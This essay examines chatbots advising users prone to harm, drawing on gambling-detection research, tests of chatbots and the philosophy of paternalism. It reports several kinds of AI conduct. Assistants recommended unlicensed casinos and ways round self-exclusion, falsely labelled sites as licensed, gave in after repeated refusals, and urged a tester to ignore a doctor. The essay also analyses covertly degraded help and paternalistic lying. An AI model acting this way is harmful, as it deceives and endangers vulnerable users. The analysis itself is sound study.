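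In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

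If the allegation is true, this may be the clearest example of competent-looking advice doing more harm than poor advice. Reducing such a drug gradually is usually safer than stopping suddenly, so the schedule could have been reasonable advice on how to come off it. The danger was in deciding to come off it without a doctor. She might have gone back to one if the answer had been vague or obviously muddled, but the neat schedule gave her a way to go ahead. Exposure usually means taking more of a drug, but here the harm came from taking fewer doses.

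Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a Florida pastor's July 2026 lawsuit, which concerns delayed care rather than drugs. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. He survived. If his account is right, more accurate advice would have helped him. But people might trust a more accurate chatbot enough to delay care for the illnesses it still missed.

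### Drugs with no accurate dose

Sometimes nobody has the information that the user wants. Some people inject unapproved peptides (short chains of amino acids), hoping to heal injuries, build muscle or live longer. By 2025 researchers had published only a few small human studies of BPC-157, one of the best known. That is too little evidence for any model to work out a safe dose, and a competent answer has to begin with that fact.

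A chatbot could still give accurate advice about avoiding infection, or warn that the vial may be mislabeled. This would make each injection somewhat safer for people who were going to inject anyway. But correct hygiene instructions can make an untested drug look like ordinary medicine, and a newcomer who starts because of them takes on all the drug's unknown risks.

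## Can a model tell which users are prone to harm?

The same advice on clean injection can protect one person and harm another, and the average effect doesn't show this. If a chatbot's betting advice saves 97 people £10 each and costs three others £200 each, the average user is £3.70 better off, and a developer who looks only at the average will see an improvement. To protect the three without reducing the benefit to the 97, the model needs a way to tell the two groups apart.

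### Same advice, different results

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a randomly chosen group an AI business assistant powered by GPT-4.

On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue or profit. But in their working paper, Otis and colleagues reported that businesses that had been performing well did just over 15% better with it, while those that had been performing poorly did about 8% worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and describes the gain as less certain. If the two groups were the same size, a 15% gain and a 10% loss would average out to a 2.5% gain, which is hard to detect because small-business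 profits vary so much.

The weaker and stronger businesses seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice. The gap apparently came from which suggestions the owners put into practice. A model given only their questions would therefore have had little chance of identifying the owners its advice would hurt. Their earlier results separated the two groups, but a chatbot has those only if the user shares them.

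The same thing could easily happen with betting tips, although running a shop is not gambling and a struggling shopkeeper is not necessarily prone to harm in the way a compulsive bettor is. Two people could ask about tonight's match in the same words and get the same answer, and one might then bet £10 while the other bets their rent money.

### What a chatbot and a bookmaker can see

Bookmakers have been trying to identify customers in trouble for years, and they have different information from a chatbot.

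| Sign of trouble | What a chatbot can see | What a betting operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Whatever the user mentions | Every loss on its own site |
| Chasing | A question about winning money back | Repeated deposits in one session |
| Time spent | The times of the user's messages | Length of sessions, number of gambling days |
| Self-exclusion | A request for sites outside the scheme | The customer's own request to be shut out |
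| Debts, motives, urgency | Often, in the user's own words | Rarely |
| Betting elsewhere | Whatever the user mentions | Usually nothing |

The betting operator has a nearly complete record of behaviour on its own site, while the chatbot has only fragments, but some are very informative. A user may tell the chatbot that he needs £400 by Friday to pay his landlord, which a deposit record wouldn't show. In trading, he may mention that he is using borrowed money. In self-medication, he may ask how to get a stronger effect or how to stop a prescribed medicine.

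A single question often reveals little about whether a user is prone to harm, and a model with no memory of earlier conversations responds to the tenth request of the night as if it were the first. With memory, it could detect that the stakes a user mentions have doubled since last week.

A request for gambling sites outside a self-exclusion scheme, which lets people block themselves from licensed sites, is probably the strongest sign a chatbot gets that a user is prone to harm, because people who have not blocked themselves have little need of such a list. But it is not proof. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, describe a study of 7,732 online gamblers who had excluded themselves, in which half of those who chose a six-month block had held their account for less than a week. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms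 to predict self-reported problem gambling* also concluded that some problem gamblers never self-exclude and that some people who do are not problem gamblers. Journalists and worried relatives may ask about these sites too.

### How well operators' algorithms work

Auer and Griffiths tested how well betting records predict self-reported gambling problems. They used data from customers of a North American gambling website who had answered the Problem Gambling Severity Index, on which a score of 8 or more marks problem gambling. The site offers lottery, casino and bingo games as well as sports betting. After removing people who had rushed through the questions or played only the lottery, they had 963 players, of whom 168 (17%) were problem gamblers. They trained five algorithms on 80% of the players, using each person's age, gender and previous 30 days of gambling, and tested them on the rest.

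A common measure of such algorithms is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other player. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect algorithm scores 1. The best of the five, logistic regression, scored 0.789. The results were much weaker for deciding which players to flag, which is what an operator has to do.

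| Method | Problem gamblers it caught | Flags that were correct | Players classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 52% | 23% | 67% |
| Gradient boosting | 17% | 36% | 83% |
| Random forest | 10% | 27% | 82% |
| Flagging nobody | 0% | – | 83% |

The logistic regression figures are consistent with a test group of 193 players in which the algorithm flagged 65 people, 15 of them problem gamblers, and missed another 14. About 23% of the flagged players were problem gamblers, compared with about 15% of the whole group, so flagged players were only about one and a half times as likely to be problem gamblers as players picked at random. The last column is a poor guide because an algorithm can score 83% while missing every problem gambler.

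The algorithms had even more difficulty identifying the 44 players who reported the most serious harm. Logistic regression identified 60% of those in the test group, but 95% of the players it flagged had not reported such harm. The test group must have contained only a handful of these 44 players, so the 60% figure is very uncertain. Auer and Griffiths were looking for the most useful warning signs rather than the best cut-off, and a better cut-off might improve the results. Auer works for Neccton, a company that sells player-monitoring software, so he had no obvious reason to make the method look weak.

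Algorithms are better at recognising people at the extremes of gambling risk than those in the middle. Auer and Griffiths describe a 2022 French study in which Perrot and colleagues examined 8,172 people who played poker or bet on sports or horses. Their model correctly classified 85% of problem gamblers and 84% of people with no problem, but only 12% of those at moderate risk. A warning might do the most good for this middle group, before their gambling becomes severe.

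What users might tell a chatbot could help identify those prone to harm. Heirene et al. (2026) studied customers of online sports and race betting sites and got an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75 from account data alone. Adding survey answers raised it to between 0.76 and 0.85, mainly because of two questions about how many gambling accounts customers held and how satisfied they were with their gambling. A chatbot can ask both questions, but it would lack the account data, and someone in a hurry to place a bet may not answer honestly.

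### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better detector would be wrong about most of the users it flagged if few users were at risk. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users are prone to gambling harm, slightly more than the 2.4% of British adults who score 8 or more on the index. Suppose also that the detector flags 80% of them (its *sensitivity*) and does not flag 95% of everyone else (its *specificity*).

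Out of 1,000 users, 30 are at risk, and the detector flags 24 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 970, or about 48 people. Of the 72 or so people it flags, only 24 are at risk, which is one in three. In general, if a share *p* of users is at risk,

share of flags that are correct = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The result depends heavily on *p*, so it matters who is asking. Auer and Griffiths cite a meta-analysis that found problem gambling in about 8 to 9% of sports bettors and in a similar share of people who gamble on financial markets.

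The sample gives a rough estimate of the share of problem gamblers among people who ask how to win back their losses. Before Auer and Griffiths removed the lottery-only players, 54% of the 1,611 players had at least sometimes returned to try to win back lost money, and 13% were problem gamblers. Even if every problem gambler had chased losses, they would make up 24% (13/54) of the chasers. The table shows how often a flag would be correct in each group. The last column uses the logistic regression's sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 70%, inferred from its other results.

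| Who is asking | Share at risk | Correct flags, 80%/95% detector | Correct flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 3% | 33% | 5% |
| Sports bettors | 8.5% | 60% | 14% |
| People asking how to win back losses | 24% | 83% | 35% |

So the share of the detector's flags that are correct rises from one in three to five in six, or 83%. That figure is probably too high, because a detector that reads conversations would already have used the question about losses to reach its 80% sensitivity, and starting from 24% because of that question counts the same evidence twice. But the true share at risk could be above 24%, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with chasing losses may be in more trouble than someone who ticks "sometimes" on a questionnaire.

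Several signs together can be much stronger evidence than one. A flag from the 80%/95% detector multiplies the odds that a user is at risk by 16 (0.80/0.05). For a user with a 3% risk, one flag raises the probability to 33%, and a second, independent flag of the same strength would raise it to 89%. But signs in a conversation are rarely independent. If a man mentions a large loss, a deadline and a wish to win the money back, all three may come from the same bad evening.

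Whether a one-in-three chance is enough depends on what the model does next. If it mentions a helpline, the two people who don't need it lose a few seconds. Refusing to answer them, or reporting them to someone, would be much worse for them.

### What chatbots do when the signs are obvious

Detecting which users are prone to harm matters little if a chatbot gives the same answer even when a user has told it about their problem. Several tests in 2026 included the warning sign in the user's question.

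*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, March 2026) reports an Investigate Europe test of seven chatbots in ten countries. In three-quarters of replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe. When reporters asked for casinos outside the British self-exclusion scheme, all seven named some. Some answers added a warning, while others presented the lack of restrictions as an attraction. Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed operators.

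OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that in this case it had refused while offering factual information and lawful alternatives. That is hard to reconcile with the reporters' account that ChatGPT listed casinos outside the scheme and told players to do their own safety checks.

An investigation involving The Guardian found that users could push some of the biggest AI platforms into recommending illegal casinos and suggesting ways around gambling safeguards, according to eWeek's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026).

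Many of the reporters' questions were leading, so the three-quarters figure doesn't show how often ordinary users get such answers. The test also did not follow any real gamblers, although OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the result as direct harm to vulnerable people.

A Dutch study from the autumn included more ordinary questions. It came from KVA, which certifies websites that send customers to gambling operators. Researchers at XY Legal Solutions carried it out in August and September, according to *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026). They put three series of three questions to ten assistants, starting with neutral questions about popular casinos (Noeken, 2026, *Onderzoek KVA*).

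All ten chatbots in a Dutch study named at least one gambling operator without a Dutch licence (Walsh, 2026, *Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved*). Four, including Grok, did so after a single question. Five, including Grok again, refused twice in one series of questions and then gave names on the third. Copilot, Le Chat and Gemini also implied that some unlicensed sites were legal. Copilot listed 50 "legal" casinos and said all of them were connected to the national self-exclusion register, which was false for the unlicensed ones.

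Because of that last mistake, a man who has excluded himself, or who wants to keep that option, might pick a casino from the list believing the register covers it. More accurate advice would help him. KVA describes its sample as indicative and notes that answers vary between attempts. It also has an interest in the result, because the websites it certifies compete with chatbots for gamblers' attention.

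Prem and Kshirsagar tested whether chatbots that can state a law also take it into account when they give advice. They ran five chatbots ten times each in October. Every chatbot mentioned that Texas bans betting on elections when asked directly. When a user in Austin asked where to bet $100 on the Senate race, the chatbots sent him to a betting venue in 48 of 50 runs and presented it as lawful in 37. Fewer than half of these answers mentioned the ban.

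In Prem and Kshirsagar's test, the chatbots had the user's location and could state the law, but often failed to connect the two. A chatbot could similarly fail to connect a user's debts with his request for odds, even if he mentions the debts one sentence earlier. However, lawyers dispute whether the Texas ban covers prediction markets, and a $100 bet is no sign of a gambling problem. The researchers also turned off memory and used new sessions, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot would use something a person had said the week before.

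### Do warnings fade as a conversation goes on?

Tulane's *CNET* (2025), a university news item, describes a small test by a CNET journalist. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, then asked for betting advice again. Both gave him new recommendations without acknowledging the gambling problem. Yumei He, a management researcher at Tulane, suggested that the models had probably given more weight to his first request than to the question that mentioned the problem. The test used the models of September 2025, so newer ones may do better.

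Longer tests with medicines and drugs suggest the same thing. *No license required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) tested companion chatbots, which play a character for the user. The chatbots at first discouraged stopping medication abruptly. Later, two characters supported coming off antidepressants with the characters themselves as supervisors and wrote personalised plans for it, and one urged the tester to ignore the doctor.

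PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT usually warned researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers, but then gave them detailed plans for drug use or self-injury. The researchers, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous. Giving dangerous help alongside a warning is a different failure from giving warnings that weaken over time.

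None of these tests placed the same question early in some conversations and late in others, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the user said earlier. People who press a chatbot for an answer also rephrase and argue, as the Dutch researchers did before five assistants gave way. The distinction may not matter much for a user prone to harm, who is likely both to talk at length and to keep pressing. Sam Nelson's conversations with ChatGPT reportedly went from refusals to personal drug advice over about 18 months, far longer than any of these tests.

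Alternatively, a model could make every answer safe enough for vulnerable users without having to identify them. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well language models answer people's questions, grades responses partly in this way. For instance, an answer loses marks if it describes leveraged trading without acknowledging that such trading is unsuitable for people who can't afford the losses. This approach avoids misidentifying users and requires no personal data. But users who see the same caution every day may stop reading it, and a general warning doesn't address the situation of someone who has just said he is betting his rent.

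### Privacy, stigma and learning to hide

A model that looks for signs of addiction or debt has to treat what users confide as evidence about them, and many people confide in chatbots because the conversation feels private. In a survey for the price comparison service Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 17% of British adults had told AI something they had never told another person, including 35% of those under 35. Common reasons for turning to AI were that it is private and anonymous (20%) and that it won't judge (18%). About one in five said they would feel embarrassed or judged if they asked a professional.

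Detection across conversations also requires the company to keep a record, and a file on someone's gambling debts or drug use can harm them if it leaks. The company could also misuse the record, because a score that identifies a person who can't stop betting is as useful for selling to him as for protecting him. Auer and Griffiths note that many jurisdictions require operators to respond to a high-risk score with steps such as excluding the customer from marketing. A chatbot company that earned commission on bets would need a similar rule.

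However, a company may not need to store much data. Heirene et al. found that 30 days of betting data predicted problems about as well as six months. Auer and Griffiths found that adding the amounts players deposited, bet, won and lost did not improve predictions based on how often and how long they played. Neither study used conversations, where one remark from months ago, such as a mention of addiction treatment, could matter more than anything since.

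False alarms also cause harm. With the 80%/95% detector, two out of three flagged users in a general population would have no gambling problem, and some would resent being treated as addicts for asking about odds. Some groups may also be wrongly flagged more often than others. In Auer and Griffiths' logistic regression, being male roughly doubled the odds of problem gambling, and younger players were at higher risk. An algorithm that uses these patterns will flag a young man sooner than an older woman who bets the same way. A chatbot might do this even if nobody intended it, by inferring age and sex from how people write.

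Users can also learn to hide signs of risk. If mentioning a debt brings a lecture or a refusal, a bettor can open a new conversation and leave the debt out. A betting operator's customer can't hide his deposits as easily, though he can open an account elsewhere. Suppose half of the at-risk users whom the 80%/95% detector would have caught learn to keep quiet. In every 1,000 users, it then catches 12 of the 30 at risk instead of 24 and still wrongly flags about 48 others, so only one flag in five is correct. The 12 who hide also get worse advice than before, because the model no longer has the facts it needs to tailor its answers to them.

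## Is it ever right to give someone worse help for their own good?

A model that knows a user is prone to harm must still decide how to answer him. Suppose it is certain that Martin will stake £60 if he gets accurate tips and his usual £20 if he doesn't. It could give him the tips anyway, give them with a warning or a limit on his stake, or openly refuse. It could also give him *degraded help*, meaning help that an adviser deliberately makes worse. Degraded help is covert if the adviser hides this, for instance by presenting useless tips as its best effort.

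The table compares the four responses using the invented figures from Martin's first Saturday.

| Response | Best result for Martin | Worst result for Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | Stakes £60 and loses £3 | The same |
| Help with a warning or limit | Keeps to £20 and loses £1 | Ignores it and loses £3 |
| Open refusal | Goes to bed and loses nothing | Goes to a tipster and loses £4.50 |
| Covertly degraded help | Sees that the tips are useless, bets £20 and loses £2 | Believes the tips and loses £9 |

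On average, refusing to help Martin costs him less than helping him fully if the chance that he goes to the tipster is below two in three. Secretly giving him worse help costs him less than full help only if the chance that he believes the tips is below one in seven.

Some philosophers would still object to protecting Martin from his own choices, even if it prevented all his financial losses.

### Mill's case for warning people and then standing back

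In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good, whether physical or moral. He thought people are usually the best judges of their own affairs, and that choosing one's own way of life is valuable even when others would have chosen better.

Mill's best-known example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and he knows it, he must be free to cross. Similarly, Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poisons, since any buyer would want to know that a substance is poisonous. But he thought it should not demand a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because some people with a legitimate use could not get one.

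This is the argument for giving full help with warnings. The written principles for an AI model in *SIGMA* (2026) include nearly the same rule, that the model should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice.

Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. The last could cover a man chasing his losses at two in the morning.

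Mill was writing about force, though, and a chatbot that declines to give tips doesn't force anyone to do anything. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will benefit them. Lying clearly meets the first condition, and so does withholding information that the person has a right to have.

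A doctor who hides a diagnosis from a patient is therefore acting paternalistically, but a chatbot that won't pick football bets for Martin probably isn't, because he has no right to its picks and can look elsewhere. So a refusal needs less justification than a ban or a lie, though the case for refusing must be stronger when the user has nowhere else to go, like someone without a doctor who asks about a dose.

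### When is a harmful choice really the person's own?

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, developed exceptions like Mill's into a theory. *Hard paternalism* protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. *Soft paternalism* intervenes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind. He thought a choice produced by ignorance, coercion or drugs can be as foreign to a person as someone else's choice.

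Hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary. Feinberg lists many things that can make a choice less voluntary, including manipulation, mistaken beliefs, fatigue, agitation, alcohol, pain, compulsion and time pressure. But he points out that it would be absurd to call a choice voluntary only if none of these were present. If any false belief about consequences made a choice involuntary, nobody could voluntarily make a losing bet, and if any pain did, nobody with a headache could voluntarily take an aspirin.

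Feinberg argues that the more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to leave it alone. By this standard, an agitated man's £10 bet is his own business, but his agitation is a good reason not to help him bet the rent. Stopping epilepsy medicine can kill, so the choice to stop must be highly voluntary.

A choice can be foolish and still be voluntary. Feinberg defends the gambler who sincerely prefers a short, exciting life to a long, careful one, because that preference expresses who he is. Feinberg also thinks people can act voluntarily out of weakness of will, as when someone who knows better lights another cigarette.

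Addiction is harder to classify. Compulsion is on Feinberg's list, but it comes in degrees and affects some choices more than others. A man who can't stop betting may still be able to decide whether to take a headache tablet. Feinberg also says that a dim awareness that heroin is addictive isn't enough to make starting on it voluntary, and he suggests that meeting advanced addicts might help someone understand the danger. If the person fully grasped it and still wanted the drug, Feinberg would count the choice as voluntary. Similarly, a bettor can know the bookmaker's margin without grasping what it would be like to lose his home.

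A short crisis is easier to handle, because waiting often settles the question. Feinberg imagines a drunk man who agrees to a dangerous proposal, then agrees again the next morning when he is sober and well informed. A soft paternalist then has no grounds for stopping him. A bet on tonight's match can't wait until morning, but if it loses money on average, someone who is made to wait misses only the excitement.

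Somebody still has to judge whether a choice is voluntary enough, and the user is often the best person to do it, provided he does it in advance. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Feinberg says that a weak-willed person can exercise his autonomy by inviting restraint in this way. If Martin tells a chatbot at breakfast not to help him stake more than £20, and it holds him to that in the evening, it is following his judgement rather than its own.

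Without such an instruction, a model may have only a few messages to go on. Soft paternalism then supports asking questions before deciding, such as how much the user can afford to lose or whether his doctor knows. The model's opinion that a bet isn't worth the risk should not count as evidence that the choice is involuntary. Feinberg warns that treating it as evidence would bring back part of hard paternalism.

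Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism goes too far. Arneson calls an absolute ban "fanaticism" when a person's whole future is at stake and the interference is slight. Feinberg's ban applied to criminal law, and he accepted that a government could tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. A chatbot's refusal is much milder than the threat of prison, so one can agree with Feinberg about the law and still think a chatbot may refuse to write a schedule for stopping a life-saving drug.

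### Measures that cost other people little

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) argue for *asymmetric paternalism*, which means favouring measures that greatly help people who are prone to error and place little burden on everyone else. Such measures are meant to protect people who make mistakes without first identifying them.

In the earlier example of 100 users, betting advice saves 97 people £10 each and costs the other three £200 each. Refusing to advise any of them would save the three £600 in total but cost the rest £970. If the chatbot instead asks everyone to set a spending limit before it gives tips, and this prevents only a tenth of the three users' losses, it saves them £60. Asking is then worthwhile if the other 97 each value the time and annoyance at less than about 62p.

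A chatbot could also show the expected loss beside each tip, or suggest a small stake that the user can change. For medicines, it could always give the maximum daily dose along with the usual one.

Critics worry about where this leads. Cato Unbound describes the proposals of Camerer and colleagues, among others, as ranging from mild to "downright intrusive". Designers may also underestimate the burden a measure puts on others, since a question that takes ten seconds can be maddening for someone who has to answer it every day.

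Other writers think mild measures are too weak. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but that very strong evidence can justify a ban. He says Sarah Conly and others go further and defend coercion because people make so many mistakes. Mild measures may do the least for people in the most trouble, because a compulsive bettor can set his limit at £1,000. A model may then have to choose between helping him and refusing.

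### What Martin could do and what he will do

Martin would do best to take the accurate tips and keep his stake at £20. Whether he should ask for them depends on whether we consider what he could do with them or what he will do.

Philosophers discuss this problem through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version in which a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper. Martin's options rank in the same order as the professor's.

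| | Professor Procrastinate | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and reviews the paper, and the student gets a first-rate job | Gets tips, stakes £20 and loses £1 |
| Second best | Declines, and the student gets mediocre comments elsewhere and a second-rate job | Gets no tips, stakes £20 and loses £2 |
| Worst | Agrees but never reviews it, and the student gets no job | Gets tips, stakes £60 and loses £3 |

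The professor is able to write the review, but even if she agrees to, she won't write it. *Possibilists* say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. *Actualists* say she should decline, because of what will actually happen if she agrees. Likewise, a possibilist would tell Martin to get the tips and an actualist would tell him not to.

The main objection to possibilism is that acting on it can bring about the worst outcome, which matters more as the stakes rise. A woman with epilepsy might be able to show a doctor a schedule for reducing her medicine before she starts it, but if she will follow it alone, getting the schedule could kill her. Possibilists reply that someone who won't do the best thing also has a conditional duty to do the next best, so given that Martin will overbet, he should do without tips.

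The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help her student just because she herself is unreliable. In an extreme example, a murderer is able to kill nobody but will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, and actualism implies that he should kill the one.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept part of each answer. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their view that the right set of options depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". On their view, the professor should agree and write the review if the question is what she should do overall, but she should not agree if the question is only whether to agree.

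The dispute matters less for an adviser than for Martin. Martin controls his own stake, but the chatbot doesn't, so even a possibilist adviser has to take his likely behaviour as given. The possibilists Erik Carlson and Fred Feldman likewise say that the professor's adviser should tell her to decline if nothing anyone says will get her to write the review.

Feldman accepts that such advice is false, because he thinks the professor ought to agree. He compares it to telling a child to turn left when we want him to turn right, because the child always does the opposite of what we say. But an adviser seldom needs to say anything false. It can tell Martin that he will probably stake more if he gets tips, so he would be better off without them. This is honest, and it might also change what he does.

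In practice, an adviser can only estimate how likely Martin is to triple his stake. On the table's figures, giving him tips raises his average loss if that probability is above 50% and lowers it if it is below 50%.

The adviser, too, can be like Professor Procrastinate and fail to carry out the best plan. Giving tips now and refusing later if the stakes grow would be best if the model did later refuse, but several chatbots in the Dutch gambling study refused twice and gave in on the third request. A developer that knows its model behaves this way should not count on a later refusal when deciding what the model may say at the start.

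### Why covertly bad help is worse than a refusal

If a chatbot refuses to give Martin tips, he can explain that it has misjudged him, ask someone else or give up, but if it secretly gives him useless tips, he can't respond because he doesn't know they are useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism draws a similar contrast between coercion, which attaches worse consequences to some choices, and lies, which can make a choice harder to carry out while hiding the difficulty.

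Secretly giving someone worse help can mislead them even if every sentence is true. The chatbot could leave out its best picks and let Martin assume he has seen them all. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, excerpted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), rules out giving a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why.

Losing the chance to ask elsewhere is most dangerous with medicines. Someone who is refused an answer can phone a pharmacist, but someone who gets a deliberately poor answer doesn't think he needs to. There is also no reliably safe way to be wrong about a dose. If the chatbot gives one that is too low to relieve his pain, he may conclude that its figures are too cautious and take far more next time.

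Secrecy also hides the adviser's mistakes. A model will sometimes misjudge who is prone to harm, and users it wrongly deceives can't complain as they could about a refusal, so the developer may never hear about the error.

Deceiving some users also harms users who are told the truth. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, a chatbot truthfully tells 100 that it has found no good bets, and falsely tells another 72 the same thing because it judges them to be at risk. Anyone who knows about the policy and gets this answer has to allow for a 42% chance that it is a lie. The truthful warnings then become easier to dismiss, including for the bettors who most need them.

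A protective measure may still work when people know its purpose. The encyclopedia describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much after they learned that someone had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. A suggested £20 stake might still influence Martin if the chatbot told him why it suggested that amount.

### Can a harmless lie be right?

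The best defence of deception is a case where a small lie prevents a terrible loss. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a schedule for coming off his epilepsy medicine. The chatbot falsely says that nobody can draw one up without a blood test. He goes to his doctor, who persuades him to keep taking the drug, and he never finds out about the lie.

Arneson raises a milder case, in which someone exaggerates the dangers of smoking so that a woman called Sally won't start. Followers of Kant would usually condemn both lies because they fail to respect a person's right to make their own decisions. But if something more important can justify a lie, saving a life looks like a strong enough reason.

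However, the fair comparison for the lie is the best honest answer, not handing over the schedule. The chatbot could refuse, explain that stopping the drug can kill, and help the man describe to his doctor the side effects that make him want to stop. The lie does better only with people who would ignore this answer but believe the story about the blood test.

Suppose that 80 out of 100 such people would see a doctor after an honest refusal, and 85 would after the lie. The lie then protects five more people but deceives all 100. If another five later discover the truth, dismiss the real warnings along with the false one, and stop taking the drug without a doctor's help, the lie has no net benefit.

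A model also differs from a doctor who has known one patient for years, because its way of responding acts as a rule for everyone who seems to be in the same position. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism gives the argument that a rule permitting paternalism is bad if paternalism does more harm than good overall and nobody can tell the helpful cases from the harmful ones.

*Position* (2026) goes further and treats honesty as a limit on how an AI may help people, rather than as one benefit to weigh against others. It calls flattery and paternalism mirror images because both deceive people, flattery to win their approval and paternalism to improve their results.

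A drawback of an absolute rule against lying is that it forbids a lie even in a rare emergency where nothing honest would work. Arneson's argument is a good reason to think a lie could be right in such an emergency, but a much weaker reason to build a chatbot that lies whenever it thinks it is in one, because the chatbot will rarely be able to tell from a conversation that every honest answer would fail.

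### Is the adviser to blame for what the user does?

Even honest advice can contribute to harm. If Martin stakes £60 on a chatbot's accurate tips and loses £3, the chatbot has helped cause that loss, although he chose to place the bet.

Under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, a person is not wronged by something he consents to. Feinberg relies on it in cases where one person helps another take a risk. On this view, accurate tips don't wrong Martin if his choice is voluntary enough and he understands the risk. This defence weakens as his choice becomes less voluntary, so an adviser who knows about an addiction is more to blame than one who doesn't.

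Mill similarly thought that if people may do something at their own risk, others must be free to advise them to do it. But he was unsure about advisers who make a living by promoting what society considers harmful, and he could not decide whether the law should let people run gambling houses. His doubt would apply to a chatbot that earned commission on bets, but much less to one that only answered a question about tonight's match.

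An adviser who secretly gives worse help cannot argue that the person consented to the risk. Martin knows roughly what he is betting on when he follows honest tips, but he has not agreed to the risk he takes when he believes deliberately useless ones. The £9 loss from the useless tips is therefore the adviser's fault in a way that the £3 loss from the honest tips is not.

An adviser can also argue that the user would have gone ahead anyway, which is a reasonable defence if the advice made things better. If Martin would otherwise have gone to the tipster, the accurate tips saved him £1.50, and it would be strange to blame the chatbot for a loss it reduced. The defence is much weaker for a chatbot that sends tips to people who weren't planning to bet.

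Refusing doesn't always free an adviser from blame either. In an earlier volume of the same work, Feinberg argued that failing to prevent harm can sometimes be a cause of it, and that the law can reasonably require people to make easy rescues. A chatbot may have good reasons not to discuss doses, but if a man says he has taken too many paracetamol tablets, it should tell him to get emergency medical help immediately. Whoever designed it to say nothing would share the blame for any harm that followed.

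## How should a helpfulness target count users who are prone to harm?

A chatbot's designers share some of the blame for harm its answers contribute to. One of their most important choices is the *helpfulness target*, the standard they use to train a model's answers or judge whether they are helpful. If they grade only the quality of the tips, Martin's £60 Saturday counts as a success, even though he lost more than he would have without them.

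### One question, four grades

Suppose a man who has lost £200 by 10 p.m. asks a chatbot, "Which bets will win back what I lost?" A developer could grade the answer by its accuracy, the man's immediate approval, his approval after he has had time to think, or what happens to him.

If the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of stakes on average, a bet at odds of 2 wins about 48% of the time. If the man stakes £200 on it, he has a 48% chance of recovering his losses and a 52% chance of being £400 down. The chatbot could tell him this and advise him to stop, or it could list the night's five best-priced bets with correct probabilities. Both answers are accurate, so a grader who only looks for errors can't choose between them.

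A target based on immediate approval favours the list, because he asked for bets and doesn't want to be told to stop. He might rate the list even higher without the probabilities.

By the next morning he may be grateful for the advice that annoyed him. But his considered approval also depends on luck. If 100 people in his position each stake £200 at odds of 2, 48 might win and 52 lose, leaving the group down another £800. If all the winners approve of the advice, half the losers disapprove and the other half don't answer the survey, the advice still gets 65% approval. A better survey would ask people how they want the chatbot to respond the next time they are chasing losses.

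Measured outcomes come closest to what matters, but a chatbot company seldom sees its users' betting accounts. Luck also affects outcomes. In about 29% of such groups of 100, winners would outnumber losers, and the bad advice would look profitable. Measuring stakes avoids much of this problem, because multiplying them by the bookmaker's margin gives the expected loss.

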